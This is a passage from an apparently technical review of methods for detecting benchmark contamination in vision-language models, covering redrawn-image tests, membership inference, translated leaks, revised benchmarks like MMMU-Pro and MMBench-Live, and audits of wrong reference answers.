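| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 37.78 | 69.29 | +31.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA, one epoch | 52.53 | 44.24 | −8.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA, three epochs | 54.34 | 38.18 | −16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.02 | 78.18 | +16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA, one epoch | 77.37 | 73.33 | −4.04 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA, three epochs | 91.52 | 67.47 | −24.05 |
| Qwen2-VL, all weights, three epochs | 96.77 | 44.04 | −52.73 |

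The paper's main comparison gives slightly different figures for the contaminated Qwen2-VL models. Those figures match the results of runs in which the researchers mixed MMStar with five other benchmarks, including MMMU. The rule flagged every contaminated model in both sets of runs.

The method also detected contamination when the models had trained on reworded questions, although sometimes by a small margin. One LLaVA-1.5 model gained 9.5 points on the original MMStar items from a single epoch of this training, but it scored only 1.2 points (six questions) lower on the altered items than on the originals.

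A trial with real photographs helps rule out flaws in the generated images as the cause. NaturalBench contains pairs of similar photos with different answers to the same question. After one epoch of LoRA training on one half of the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.53% on that half and 61.37% on the other. The clean model scored about 66% on both halves.

### How other detectors did on the same models

Park and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same contaminated models. CircularEval rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right under every rotation. Choice confusion replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which should make the item easier for a model that understands it. The researchers also adapted the idea of multimodal leakage by measuring accuracy with the images removed and counting any rise above the clean model's accuracy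 as a sign of leakage.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar. For the first three tests, each figure is the change in points from the model's ordinary score. For the image-removed test, it is the difference from the clean model's image-removed accuracy.

| Test | Clean | LoRA, after 1 / 2 / 3 epochs | Standard training, after 1 / 2 / 3 epochs | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn images | +31.5 | −8.3 / −13.1 / −16.2 | −8.5 / −11.5 / −13.7 | 6 of 6 |
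| CircularEval | −11.7 | −23.4 / −5.1 / +1.2 | −16.0 / −26.1 / −28.7 | 4 of 6 |
| Replaced options | +34.1 | +1.0 / +15.0 / +14.8 | +21.0 / +17.4 / +12.1 | 0 of 6 |
| Image removed | 0 | +7.3 / +10.3 / +11.1 | +0.4 / +7.5 / −10.7 | 5 of 6 |

CircularEval is unreliable here because clean models also lose points under rotation, so a drop means little without a clean copy for comparison. A model that has memorized the wording of the right option can also pass every rotation, which may be why CircularEval missed the models with two and three epochs of LoRA training. But rotation can't explain the gain of 1.2 points if the original order counts as one of the rotations, as it normally does. A model can't be right under every rotation more often than it is right under the original order, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

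The replaced-options test failed completely under the researchers' rule, which required the score to fall. But the clean model gained 34.1 points, while no contaminated model gained more than 21.0. If the researchers had compared scores with a clean copy, as they did for CircularEval and the image-removed test, this test would have identified all six contaminated models. It can therefore detect contamination, but it needs a clean reference to do so.

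Removing the image detected five of the six contaminated models, although one of those rose by only 0.4 points, or two questions. The model it missed scored 8.7% without images, far below chance. After three epochs of standard training, that model may have stopped giving usable answers when the image was missing, or it may have reproduced memorized answers only when the image was present.

The results also vary by benchmark. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, CircularEval and the image-removed test each detected all six LLaVA-1.5 models, and the replaced-options test detected five. Park and colleagues also rate MM-Detect's approach as unreliable, but their results tables don't include it. They describe it as masking images and shuffling options, whereas MM-Detect masks words in captions.

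Three detectors that use only text did worse. One hides the answer options and checks whether the model can reproduce them. LLaVA-1.5's success rate on MMStar fell from 14.5% to 2.9% after three epochs of LoRA training on the MMStar items, though contamination should have raised it. Another compares the probability of the original text with that of shuffled versions. It gave the supposedly clean Qwen2-VL a p-value of 0.006 on MMStar, which is either a false alarm or a sign that the model wasn't clean. These failures fit the problems with likelihood scores that Xu and colleagues found in their medical audit.

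### How much memorization the new rule can miss

The altered MMStar items are much easier than the originals for clean models. Park and colleagues explain that redrawing often makes the important detail larger and clearer. The easier items help show that a contaminated model's failures aren't due to harder questions, but they also give every model an advantage. A lightly contaminated model could lose part of that advantage and still pass as clean.

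A simple calculation shows how large a leak could go unnoticed. Suppose a model memorizes a share m of the items and treats the rest as before. It gets every memorized item right in its original form and wrong in its altered form. If a clean model scores a on the originals and b on the altered items, then:

score on originals = m + (1 − m) × a

score on altered items = (1 − m) × b

The rule detects the leak only if the second score is lower than the first, which requires m > (b − a) / (1 + b − a). For LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar, this limit is 0.315 / 1.315, or 24% of the items. A leak just below the limit would raise the model's score from 38% to almost 53% undetected. For Qwen2-VL, the limit is 14%.

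After one epoch of LoRA training, the real LLaVA-1.5 model also scored about 53% on the originals, but it scored only 44% on the altered items, where the calculation predicts 53%. The training evidently lowered its accuracy on items beyond those it had memorized. Intensive training on a small set of questions may damage a model's general ability, whereas a leak scattered through a huge training set would not. Fine-tuning another copy on unrelated questions for the same time would show how much of the drop comes from such damage.

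One of the paper's trials confirms that contaminated models can pass. The researchers turned 500 items from CounterCurate, a set of paired images, into a captioning task and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. After one epoch, three of the four contaminated models scored 87.7% on the items they had trained on, compared with 72.2% for the clean model. All three scored slightly higher on the altered images, so the rule did not flag them. Part of their gain probably came from practice at the task, since they also beat the clean model by more than 11 points on the altered images.

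In a trial more likely to resemble real leaks, the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 ordinary training examples and trained LLaVA-1.5 on everything once. The model scored 51.82% on the original items, no better than the clean model's 52.05%, so the leak had not inflated its score. It scored 50.00% on the altered items, and the rule flagged it for the drop of 1.82 points. That drop amounts to eight questions out of 440, and its standard error could be as large as 3.4 points. The model also scored 6.4 points below the clean model on the altered items, which is better evidence, but an outsider testing a commercial model has no clean copy for comparison. The researchers call this a simulation of pretraining leakage, although they used data from the instruction-tuning stage.

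The rule can also flag a clean model when the altered questions are not much easier than the originals. Clean Qwen2-VL improved by only 0.91 points on RealWorldQA, or four questions, so it could have looked contaminated on a slightly different set of questions.

### Released models and the broad benchmarks

Park and colleagues also tested four released models on RealWorldQA without contaminating them. All four scored higher on the altered items: GPT-4o by 4.25 points, Gemini-2.0-Flash by 3.22, Phi-3.5-Vision by 16.18 and InternVL-2.5-8B by 0.72. The researchers assumed these models were clean and treated the results as support for their method. The results make heavy memorization of RealWorldQA unlikely, but they can't show both that the models are clean and that the method works. They also don't rule out a small leak, especially for Phi-3.5-Vision, where the altered items seem to have been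 much easier.

The method would not suit MMMU well. The generator had trouble with text and complex shapes, which are common in MMMU's diagrams, chemical structures and sheet music. Only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and 495 of MMStar's 1,500 passed the check. (The paper's text gives 478 for MMStar, but its tables give 495, and only 495 fits the percentages.) The MMStar items that passed were also somewhat easier, with clean LLaVA-1.5 scoring 37.8% on them and 32.9% on the full benchmark.

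The method also requires questions that depend on the image, because changing the picture can't change an answer the text already determines. This rules out part of MMMU. SEED-Bench's questions about everyday photos are a better fit, and the benchmark is large enough that many items would remain after strict filtering. Captions and automatic filtering cost less than $3.50 per 1,000 items, and each image takes 15 to 20 seconds on a graphics processor. On RealWorldQA, the automatic filter was stricter than the human one, keeping 294 items, 253 of which people had also kept.

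### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular item was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the model's loss, which is lower on text the model predicts well. To avoid mistaking short, predictable texts for memorized ones, some methods compare the loss on the original with the loss on slightly altered versions, assuming that the gap is larger for memorized text.

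*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) applies this to vision-language, video and audio models. Its system makes 24 altered versions of each item's text by replacing, deleting, repeating or swapping words, and leaves the image unchanged. It measures how much each alteration changes the model's loss and the meaning of the text. For each version, a small neural network uses these differences to estimate the probability that the model was trained on the item, and the system averages the 24 estimates.

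The network learns from leaks that the researchers created on purpose. They fine-tuned models on MERA, a collection of 18 Russian datasets, and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. They report the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen leaked case above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

For images, the AUC was between 96.2% and 99.7% when the detector was trained and tested on the same model. When it was trained on one model and tested on another, the AUC ranged from 65.8% to 99.5%. It averaged 88.7% over all pairs. In one video test, a detector trained on one model family and tested on another had an AUC of 53.6%, barely better than guessing, which contradicts the researchers' statement that every experiment exceeded 65%.

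These figures may overstate how well the detector recognizes individual leaked items. Its clean examples come from models not fine-tuned on this kind of question, so it could partly be learning to recognize fine-tuning itself. A better comparison would use models trained on similar questions from outside the test. The planted leaks also used only LoRA, and Emelyanov and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning or pretraining may give different results.

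The system also needs the model's loss on each item, which requires access to the model's output probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for an open model, but companies that sell access to closed models often reveal few or none of them. The paper describes possible workarounds for interfaces that reveal some probabilities, but the system doesn't include them yet.

They also ran FiMMIA on four released models and three English benchmarks, and describe its results as "almost entirely in agreement" with MM-Detect's. By their own criteria (a negative change for MM-Detect, more than 10% of items flagged for FiMMIA), the two agree in seven of twelve cases, one of which is exactly on the 10% line. FiMMIA also found no leaked COCO captions in Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers say they used COCO captions in pretraining, though perhaps not the ones in the test.

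### Why earlier results looked so good

Many earlier studies of membership inference reported high success rates on flawed test sets, in which the images the model had seen in training came from different sources than the images it hadn't. In one common set, VL-MIA, the unseen images were either newer photographs or pictures made by an image generator. A detector could succeed by telling new photos from old ones, without detecting whether the model had memorized any of them.

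Emelyanov and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers that used only the images, not the model. On VL-MIA's photographs, their classifier reached an AUC of 99.1%, compared with 94.2% for the best published membership test. On the set with generated pictures, the figures were 99.9% and 84.0%.

Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a fairer test of detectors in *OpenLVLM-MIA*. They trained a LLaVA-style model entirely on public data, so they knew exactly which images it had seen. For each of three training stages, they chose 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen images from similar sources and periods. On this test, existing detectors performed at about chance level.

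This doesn't contradict FiMMIA's high scores, because the two studies contaminated their models in very different ways. FiMMIA's models had been fine-tuned directly on small sets of test questions, while Miyamoto and colleagues mixed the images into training sets of 558,000 to 2.3 billion examples. A benchmark image that a model picked up from the web would be more like the second case, so a negative result from these detectors is weak evidence that a benchmark did not leak.

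### Leaks in another language

A benchmark can also leak through translated copies of its questions. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested this in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. They fine-tuned four text-only models on English training questions and Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, then gave the models the original English test.

With all the translated questions included, English accuracy rose for every model, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral-7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Detectors that looked for memorized English text mostly missed the leak. One detector, which uses word probabilities, did no better than chance at any level of exposure. Another shuffles the options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model still gives its old position. That detector gave a strong signal only for Llama-3.2-1B.

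Abbas and colleagues therefore measured how often a model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Random guessing would do so 6.25% of the time. For Gemma-3-1B, agreement rose from 27% without the leak to 85% with all the translated questions. For Mistral-7B, which gained the most accuracy, it rose only from 24% to 31%. The researchers caution that agreement doesn't prove contamination, since a model that knows the subject well should also give the same answer in every language. The models exposed to the leak also had more training overall, which may explain part of their gain.

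There is less evidence for vision-language models. In *Beyond English*, Adapa (2026) translated ScienceQA questions into French and found that LLaVA-1.5 scored substantially lower on them than on the English originals, with the same images. The thesis attributes this mainly to memorized English patterns. But a model that had never seen the questions would show the same drop if it understood French less well than English. Training one copy of the model on the English questions and comparing its drop in French with that of a clean copy would help separate the two explanations.

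## Scores on altered and newly written questions

Researchers also look for inflated scores by changing a whole benchmark, or writing a new one of the same kind, and retesting the same models. A model that memorized the old answers gets little help from them on new questions, so its score should fall to what it can achieve without them.

The main problem with this inference is that the new version may be harder. If a model falls from 80% to 65%, it may have memorized some of the old items, it may have relied on shortcuts that the new version removed, or the new questions may be hard enough that any test-taker would lose 15 points. An easier new version can hide a leak by raising scores, as the redrawn MMStar images did for lightly contaminated models.

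### MMMU-Pro

In September 2024, Yue and colleagues published MMMU-Pro, a revision meant to remove the shortcuts in MMMU. They made three changes and reported scores after each one, so readers can see how many points models lost at each step.

MMMU-Pro first gave MMMU's questions, without their images, to four open text-only models, ten times each. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. MMMU-Pro dropped every question that at least three of the four models could answer, then drew 60 of the remaining questions at random from each of the 30 subjects.

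The next change raised the number of options from four to ten in most questions. GPT-4o wrote the extra options, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had little to do with their images, leaving 1,730. Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds, and took a screenshot or photo of it. In this version, the model receives only the picture and has to read the question from it.

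The table follows GPT-4o through these changes. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing.

| | Chance level | GPT-4o | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 22.1% | 69.1% | 60.3% |
| Filtered questions, four options | 24.9% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| Ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% | 47.2% |
| Ten options, screenshots | 12.4% | 49.7% | 42.6% |

The extra options caused the largest raw drop, 10.7 points, but about half of it comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that could answer 53.0% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score 59.0% with ten options (0.530 + 0.470 × 0.128), which accounts for 5.7 points of the drop.

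The other five points probably reflect harder choices. Yue and colleagues found that on questions models got right with four options and wrong with ten, the models often picked whichever option came closest. We can infer little about contamination from this, because a model that had memorized the text of the right answer could still find it among ten options.

After the correction for chance, the filtering step lowered GPT-4o's score the most, by 7.3 points. All 22 models in the paper scored lower on the filtered questions, by between 1.6 and 9.2 points before correction. The original answers of students who had taken the test were about as accurate on the 577 validation questions kept in MMMU-Pro as on all 900. The strongest group scored 88.6% on both sets, and the weakest group's score fell only from 76.2% to 75.4%. The filter seems to have removed questions that were unusually easy for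 models but not for people. As in other tests without images, models could have found these questions easy because of knowledge, shortcuts or memorized text.

Leaked validation answers could also have contributed to this drop. Only a third of MMMU-Pro's questions come from the validation set, whose answers were public. Nearly all the others must come from the test set, whose answers were still private in 2024. A model trained on the validation answers would therefore have benefited less from them on MMMU-Pro. Scoring the two groups separately would test for this, since both went through the same filter, but the difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

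GPT-4o lost another 4.3 points on the screenshots, but the drop varied widely between models. LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 14.0 points, and VILA-1.5-40B fell from 35.9% to 14.1%, barely above chance. Trouble reading the text doesn't fully explain the differences, because LLaVA-OneVision-72B transcribed the questions about as accurately as InternVL2-Llama3-76B, which lost only 3.9 points. The screenshots seem to test an additional skill, reasoning about a question and a figure within one picture, so a low score on them doesn't mean the original score was inflated.

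The order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, is 0.99 between MMMU and the ten-option questions and 0.91 between MMMU and the screenshots. On the ten-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook GPT-4o for first place, with 55.0% to 54.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 42.7% on the same questions when told to answer with a letter straight away instead of reasoning first, a much larger difference than the gap between the two models.

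The stable order of models between MMMU and MMMU-Pro is only weak evidence against leaks. A fresh test should reorder models if leaks inflated some models' scores much more than others', but MMMU-Pro keeps MMMU's images and most of its wording, so a leak could raise a model's score on both.

The best models have since overcome all the difficulty that the filter added. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90.64% on the four-option form of MMMU-Pro in Vals AI's September 2026 table, while GPT-4o had earlier scored 64.7%. By then MMMU-Pro was two years old and open to the same doubts as MMMU, because Anthropic had found many MMMU-Pro images in training data. Leading models could also score well above chance on the benchmark without seeing the images.

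### Edited pictures and reworded questions

Yang and colleagues automatically alter existing items with a method they call Vision-Language Bootstrapping. Each edit changes the picture or the wording but is meant to preserve the correct answer. Some edits are meant to make the item harder and others easier.

The harder image edits add an irrelevant object or extend the background to make the picture 1.5 times its original size. The easier edit removes an irrelevant object. GPT-4V selects what to add or remove, and the image editor PowerPaint redraws the picture. The harder wording edits replace words with synonyms, rephrase the sentence, or put an irrelevant paragraph before the question. The easier edit adds a helpful description of the image.

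The vision-language model InternVL-2 then checks whether the old answer still holds. If an item fails this check five times, the test uses the original, which makes the measured effects slightly too small. Twenty people checked 2,100 of the edited items and found that the old answer still held for 96% of the images and 97% of the questions.

The table shows accuracy in percent on a tenth of SEED-Bench.

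| Change to the item | DeepSeek-VL | InternVL-2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.44 | 76.80 | 77.59 |
| Object added | 64.79 | 70.46 | 70.91 |
| Background extended | 69.39 | 74.45 | 73.70 |
| Object removed | 70.35 | 77.67 | 78.11 |
| Synonyms | 68.67 | 75.26 | 77.01 |
| Sentence rephrased | 68.51 | 74.77 | 75.89 |
| Irrelevant paragraph | 70.16 | 74.31 | 74.69 |
| Helpful description | 71.17 | 77.24 | 78.29 |

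Scores mostly fell when an edit was meant to make the question harder and rose when one was meant to make it easier, which is hard to explain by memorization. Removing an object also makes the picture differ from any copy in the training data, yet it raised the scores of six of the eight models with usable figures (a ninth model's row repeats another model's numbers). Rephrasing the sentence lowered the nine models' scores by only 0.4 to 2.8 points. Substituting synonyms sometimes lowered them a little more, but some of the synonyms were odd, such as "cookroom" for "kitchen".

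These results suggest that SEED-Bench scores did not depend heavily on remembering the exact picture or wording. They don't rule out memorization, because the edits leave the right answer unchanged, so a model that recognizes an edited item can still answer it from memory. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the new image makes a different option correct, so a model that repeated the memorized answer would be wrong.

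Part of the drop after adding objects may come from faulty edits. If the listed answer were no longer correct for 4% of those items, GPT-4o would lose about 3 points for that reason alone, almost half of its 6.7-point drop.

Yang and colleagues also combined the edits into one hard and one easy version of MM-Vet. The hard version adds an object and an irrelevant paragraph, such as one about sofas that grow and shed their cushions with the seasons. GPT-4o fell from 73.94 to 43.66 on it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.77 to 26.10. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark similar to SEED-Bench, the same combination lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 13.3 points. Answer options may keep a model on the subject, while in a free-text reply it can start discussing the added paragraph. A low score on the hard version of MM-Vet therefore mainly shows that the model is easily distracted.

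The easy version, which removes an object and adds a description, raised Yi-VL-34B's MM-Vet score from 30.55 to 60.22. GPT-4V wrote the descriptions, and some of them reveal the answer. In one MMBench example, the question asks what type of environment the picture shows, and the added description calls it a "cozy indoor living space". A weak model can therefore score well by relying on GPT-4V's description of the image.

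The team also reports that its edited versions overlap less with public training sets. This is partly because it counted an image as leaked only if its similarity to a training image was above 0.9. On MMBench, images with an added object had an average similarity of 0.815 to their originals, so an edited copy of a leaked image would often not count as leaked, even if the model still recognized it.

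### Questions made from recent material

New questions about new pictures are a stronger safeguard than edits to existing ones. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presented an automatic system for renewing MMBench, which covers 20 kinds of task, from reading text to judging how two people are related. The system produced about 5,900 new questions.

The system first has language models describe each task and the kind of picture it tends to use, such as maps for questions about spatial relations. It then collects pictures from chosen websites, Google image results uploaded within the past year, and recent Flickr uploads. A model checks the first ten results of each search and rewrites the query if fewer than seven suit the task.

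GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write a question, an answer and the steps for working out the answer from the picture. Separate programs carry out the steps, such as finding objects, estimating depth or reading text. A text-only model then works out an answer from the programs' output alone, and the item is kept only if the two answers match. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30.

Liu and colleagues checked the answers by hand for a random tenth of the images in each task, and did this three times. On average, 96.06% of the answers were correct, so a perfect model would lose about 4 points to mistakes in the answer key.

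The automatic check is meant to confirm that an answer is right. It does not establish that the picture is needed, so a new question can be free of contamination and still be answerable from its text alone. One sample question asks what relationship the interaction between two chimpanzees shows, with the options social grooming, predation, interspecific competition and parasitism. Two chimpanzees belong to the same species, so social grooming is the obvious choice even without the picture.

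The paper finds a rank correlation of 0.83 between the order of models on the old and new versions. This is encouraging, but it is based on only six models. For scores on individual tasks, the correlation is 0.43, so a model's strengths on the old questions only roughly predict its strengths on the new ones.

There is little evidence of a general fall in scores. DeepSeek-VL scored 83.04% on MMBench-Live, while Yang and colleagues measured 78.30% for it on MMBench's full development set. The rise of almost 5 points is only a rough comparison, because the two teams may have scored the answers differently. It also doesn't rule out a leak of the old questions into the training data, because easier new questions could offset the effect of a leak.

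The models used to build a benchmark may also affect scores. Liu and colleagues made a second version using Qwen models instead of GPT models. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 80.41% to 82.45% and moved from third place to first, while each of the other five models lost 2 to 3 points. Qwen3-VL may have benefited from pictures chosen by related models, although Qwen2.5-VL did not.

The team also tested for memorization with PaCoST, which compares a model's confidence in its answers to original and paraphrased questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL was more confident on the originals by an average of 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on MMBench-Live, and both differences are statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL is older than the models that wrote the MMBench-Live questions, so it can't have memorized those. About half of the gap on MMBench is therefore probably an ordinary preference for the original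 wording.

Results on edited images cast more doubt on the measure. On items altered in the style of Yang and colleagues, the difference was about 0.04, more than three times the difference on the unedited MMBench. Editing a picture should weaken a model's memory of an item, so something other than memory must be affecting its confidence. Liu and colleagues themselves treat the test as an indirect sign, sensitive mainly to memorized text.

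### Questions from new papers and news pages

For *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about figures and tables in 250 scientific papers from ten fields, all newly posted to the preprint server arXiv. The team then removed about 30% of the questions because Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly answered them correctly without the image.

Claude-Sonnet reviewed the remaining questions and discarded those whose answers it marked as wrong. According to a manual check, this step cut the share of wrong answers by 38.5% but also removed 6.15% of the good questions. The first version contained 7,328 questions on figures and 9,000 on tables.

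Claude-Sonnet came first by a wide margin, with 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables. The team warns that the model's role as a filter may have helped it, but this is less of a concern because the ranking stayed the same in a later version with the roles reversed. The team also verified 1,000 questions by hand. The models' scores on these differed from their scores on the full set by an average of 2.3 points for figures and 2.1 for tables, about what random sampling would produce.

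Shabtay and colleagues compared each model's average rank on three older benchmarks with its rank on LiveXiv. InternLM-XComposer2.5, for example, fell from 5.0 to 9.5, while Phi-3-Vision rose from 9.0 to 6.0. The researchers see the falls as a possible sign that the older benchmarks had leaked. But those benchmarks use scanned documents, ordinary charts and school science diagrams, and their scores came from the models' original publications. A model can read invoices well and plots in biology papers poorly without having memorized anything.

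The LiveXiv team also made a version from papers more than ten years old, which gives a more useful comparison. The models are much more likely to have seen these papers in training, yet their average accuracy on the figure questions was about 47% for both the old papers and the new ones. Familiarity with a paper seems to have given little advantage, unless the old figures were harder to read. GPT-4o wrote new questions for both versions, so this result can't show whether leaked questions raise scores.

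The LiveBench section of *LMMs-Eval* uses screenshots of the home pages of more than 60 news outlets, as well as material from forums such as Reddit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracts the text and describes the important pictures, then other models write, check and polish open-ended questions. Another model rates the results for authenticity, logic and clarity. The team keeps 100 to 300 of about 500 questions a month and removes unsuitable ones by hand.

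GPT-4o scored 92.0 in September 2024 and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.2. The paper argues that open models rival commercial ones on older benchmarks but fall behind on fresh material. It gives contamination as one possible reason, along with the simplicity of the old questions, but does not test this. However, the open model Qwen2-VL-72B scored 85.9, ahead of the commercial Gemini 1.5 Pro at 84.5.

The grading may also have affected the ranking. GPT-4o was the main judge. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were almost ten points apart on MMMU, but here GPT-4o mini scored 91.9, level with GPT-4o. The questions may have been too easy to separate the two, or the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

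### How to tell a leak from a harder test

Testing people on both versions would show how much harder the new one is. If people score the same on both and a model's score falls sharply, extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. Of the studies above, only MMMU-Pro comes close to meeting this condition, and only for its filtering step. Its estimated human scores for the ten-option questions and the screenshots assume that students who had written out their working would give the same answers again, so they can't show how much harder the new formats are.

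Another approach is to make questions in the same way from material dated before and after a model's training cutoff. LiveXiv compared older and newer papers this way, but not older and newer questions. A complete test would need questions that had been public for years and new ones by the same writers. MMBench-Live uses pictures that appeared online after four of the six models it tested had been released, though some may be copies of older images. Its questions were also made by a different process from the original MMBench questions, so the two sets may not be equally hard.

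The most direct check is to run a model known to be clean on both versions. Its fall gives an estimate of the added difficulty, which the tester can subtract from the fall of the model under suspicion:

unexplained fall = fall of the tested model − fall of the clean model

Suppose the clean model goes from 60% to 52% and the tested model from 80% to 65%. The unexplained fall is 15 − 8 = 7 points. This is only approximate, because a harder test does not cost every model the same number of points. Shabtay and colleagues use a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which takes this into account:

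probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They use it to predict how older models would do on a new version after retesting only three to five of them. It could also help find leaks. If all the questions within each version are equally hard, the increase in difficulty that lowered the clean model's score from 60% to 52% would lower the tested model's from 80% to about 74%. The tested model actually scored 65%, about 9 points lower than the increase in difficulty would explain.

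None of these studies compared its models with one known not to have trained on the benchmark's questions. InstructBLIP might have been suitable for the MMBench-Live comparison, because it came out shortly before MMBench and so is unlikely to have trained on its questions. This would require InstructBLIP's scores on both MMBench and MMBench-Live under the same conditions. Even then, an unexplained drop in other models' scores could occur because the new questions removed shortcuts or because the models had trained on similar tasks, rather than because the original questions had leaked.

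### Private test sets

Benchmark makers can also try to prevent leaks by keeping a test secret. MMMU at first withheld only the test answers, so a developer could still have had a strong model answer the public questions and trained on the results. Keeping the questions secret as well gives better but incomplete protection, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer might store them. A developer can also fit a model to the test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the best score.

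Keeping a test private also makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders could run the MMMU questions themselves and so discover that text-only models answer many of them. With a private test, they have to trust its owner to look for shortcuts and for mistakes in the answer key. They also can't judge whether the questions resemble the work they want a model to do. A private test is more convincing if its owner lets independent reviewers examine it, or publishes old questions when replacing them.

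A benchmark can also be split at random into a public part and a private part. The two parts should be equally hard, so a model that does clearly better on the public part has probably benefited from having seen it in training. If the split was random, MMMU's validation and test sets allowed this comparison until the test answers came out in February 2026. For a model scoring about 70%, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3 points. The comparison would still miss any leak that affected both parts, such as a textbook in the training data that students had used as a source of questions for both.

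## Audits of individual questions and their effect on rankings

A benchmark score can be misleading even if no model was trained on the questions. Some reference answers are wrong, some questions have more than one defensible answer, and others are so easy that every current model answers them correctly. Researchers look for these faults by auditing benchmarks question by question.

### How faulty questions distort a score

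Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and every current model answers the same 50 correctly. Another four have a wrong reference answer, so correct answers to them get no credit. On the remaining 46, model A answers 36 correctly and model B answers 30. A scores 86% and B scores 80%.

The four wrong reference answers limit even a perfect model to 96%. The 50 easy questions narrow the gap between the two models' overall scores. On the remaining 46 questions, A is right 78% of the time and B 65%, a gap of 13 points, compared with 6 on the full test.

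Wrong reference answers lower most scores by similar amounts, so they rarely change the order of models that have not memorized them. Suppose a share e of a four-option test has wrong reference answers, and a model's mistakes fall evenly on the other options. A model with true accuracy a then scores:

expected score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e / 3

The second term covers questions on which the model's mistake happens to match the wrong reference answer. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 85.7%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 76.3%. Ambiguous questions add noise instead, because two equally good models can choose different defensible answers and only one gets the point.

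### Matching a wrong answer

The reference answer to an MMMU-Pro question about Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* is "royal palace". *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) lists this answer as wrong. Fra Angelico was a friar who painted the subject for churches and convents. Agreement with the wrong answer can be a sign of memorization, because a model that trained on the answer key may get the point while one that knows the painting's history loses it.

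A single match with a wrong reference answer is weak evidence of leakage. By the formula above, a model with a true accuracy of 90% should match about 3% of wrong reference answers by accident, or one or two out of 50. Matching 20 of the 50 would be suspicious, but the model may have learned the same common misconception as the person who wrote the question, or been trained on the same faulty textbook that person used. Testing a model too old to have seen the benchmark would help to distinguish leakage from these other explanations.

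Auditors often look for wrong reference answers by starting with questions that every model failed. This excludes any question on which a model reproduced the wrong answer, and so hides evidence of memorization. A test for memorization would have to start from a random sample of questions.

### How many reference answers are wrong

The best-known estimate of question errors is for MMLU, a text-only exam collection. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

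*DatBench* gives a much higher figure for MMMU-Pro. All 27 of its small models failed the same 855 of the 1,730 questions. GPT-5.2, given the reference answers, then reviewed those questions and rejected about 420, or 24.3% of the benchmark. It rated 331 as ambiguous, 256 as having a wrong reference answer and 74 as having too low a resolution, with some questions in more than one group.

The leading scores suggest that the count of 256 wrong reference answers is too high. Claude Fable 5.1 missed only about 162 of the 1,730 questions, so if all 256 answers were wrong, the model must have given the same wrong answer on at least 94 questions. It is more likely that many of the reference answers were right, though memorization could also explain the matches, since Anthropic had found many MMMU-Pro images in the training data of an earlier model.

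DatBench chose a strict policy because it had questions to spare, and it acknowledges that the judge may mistake specialized reasoning for a fault. It also seems to have removed the answer options from MMMU-Pro, which is not on its list of tests kept as multiple choice. The number of questions that all 27 models failed supports this, since models guessing at random would all miss even a ten-option question only about 6% of the time. Without its options, a question that asks for the closest value can look ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer listed as correct.

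Wang and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect questions, reference answers and grading rules. The agent reported a major fault, such as a wrong answer, unclear instructions or unfair grading, in 24.7% of 8,330 tasks from 37 multimodal benchmarks. People checked 56 of the agent's major findings and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. This sample is too small to give a separate figure for multimodal benchmarks, and it doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed.

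*JMMMU-Pro* (2025) fixes two faulty questions in the Japanese version of MMMU. It also fixes the scoring program, which picked an answer at random when it couldn't find one in a model's reply, as often happened with long replies. On four-option questions, random picks give a model about a quarter of the points for these replies and make the failure harder to notice.

No one seems to have measured the error rate of the answer keys for the original MMMU, SEED-Bench or MM-Vet. Checking only suspicious questions would not reveal it. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected long-document benchmark, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. According to its limitations section, the overall error rate therefore remains unknown, and finding it would require a random audit.

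### The three filters of MMGist

*MMGist*, from June 2026, reports the most extensive filtering so far. It starts with 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro but not SEED-Bench or MM-Vet, and applies three filters in turn.
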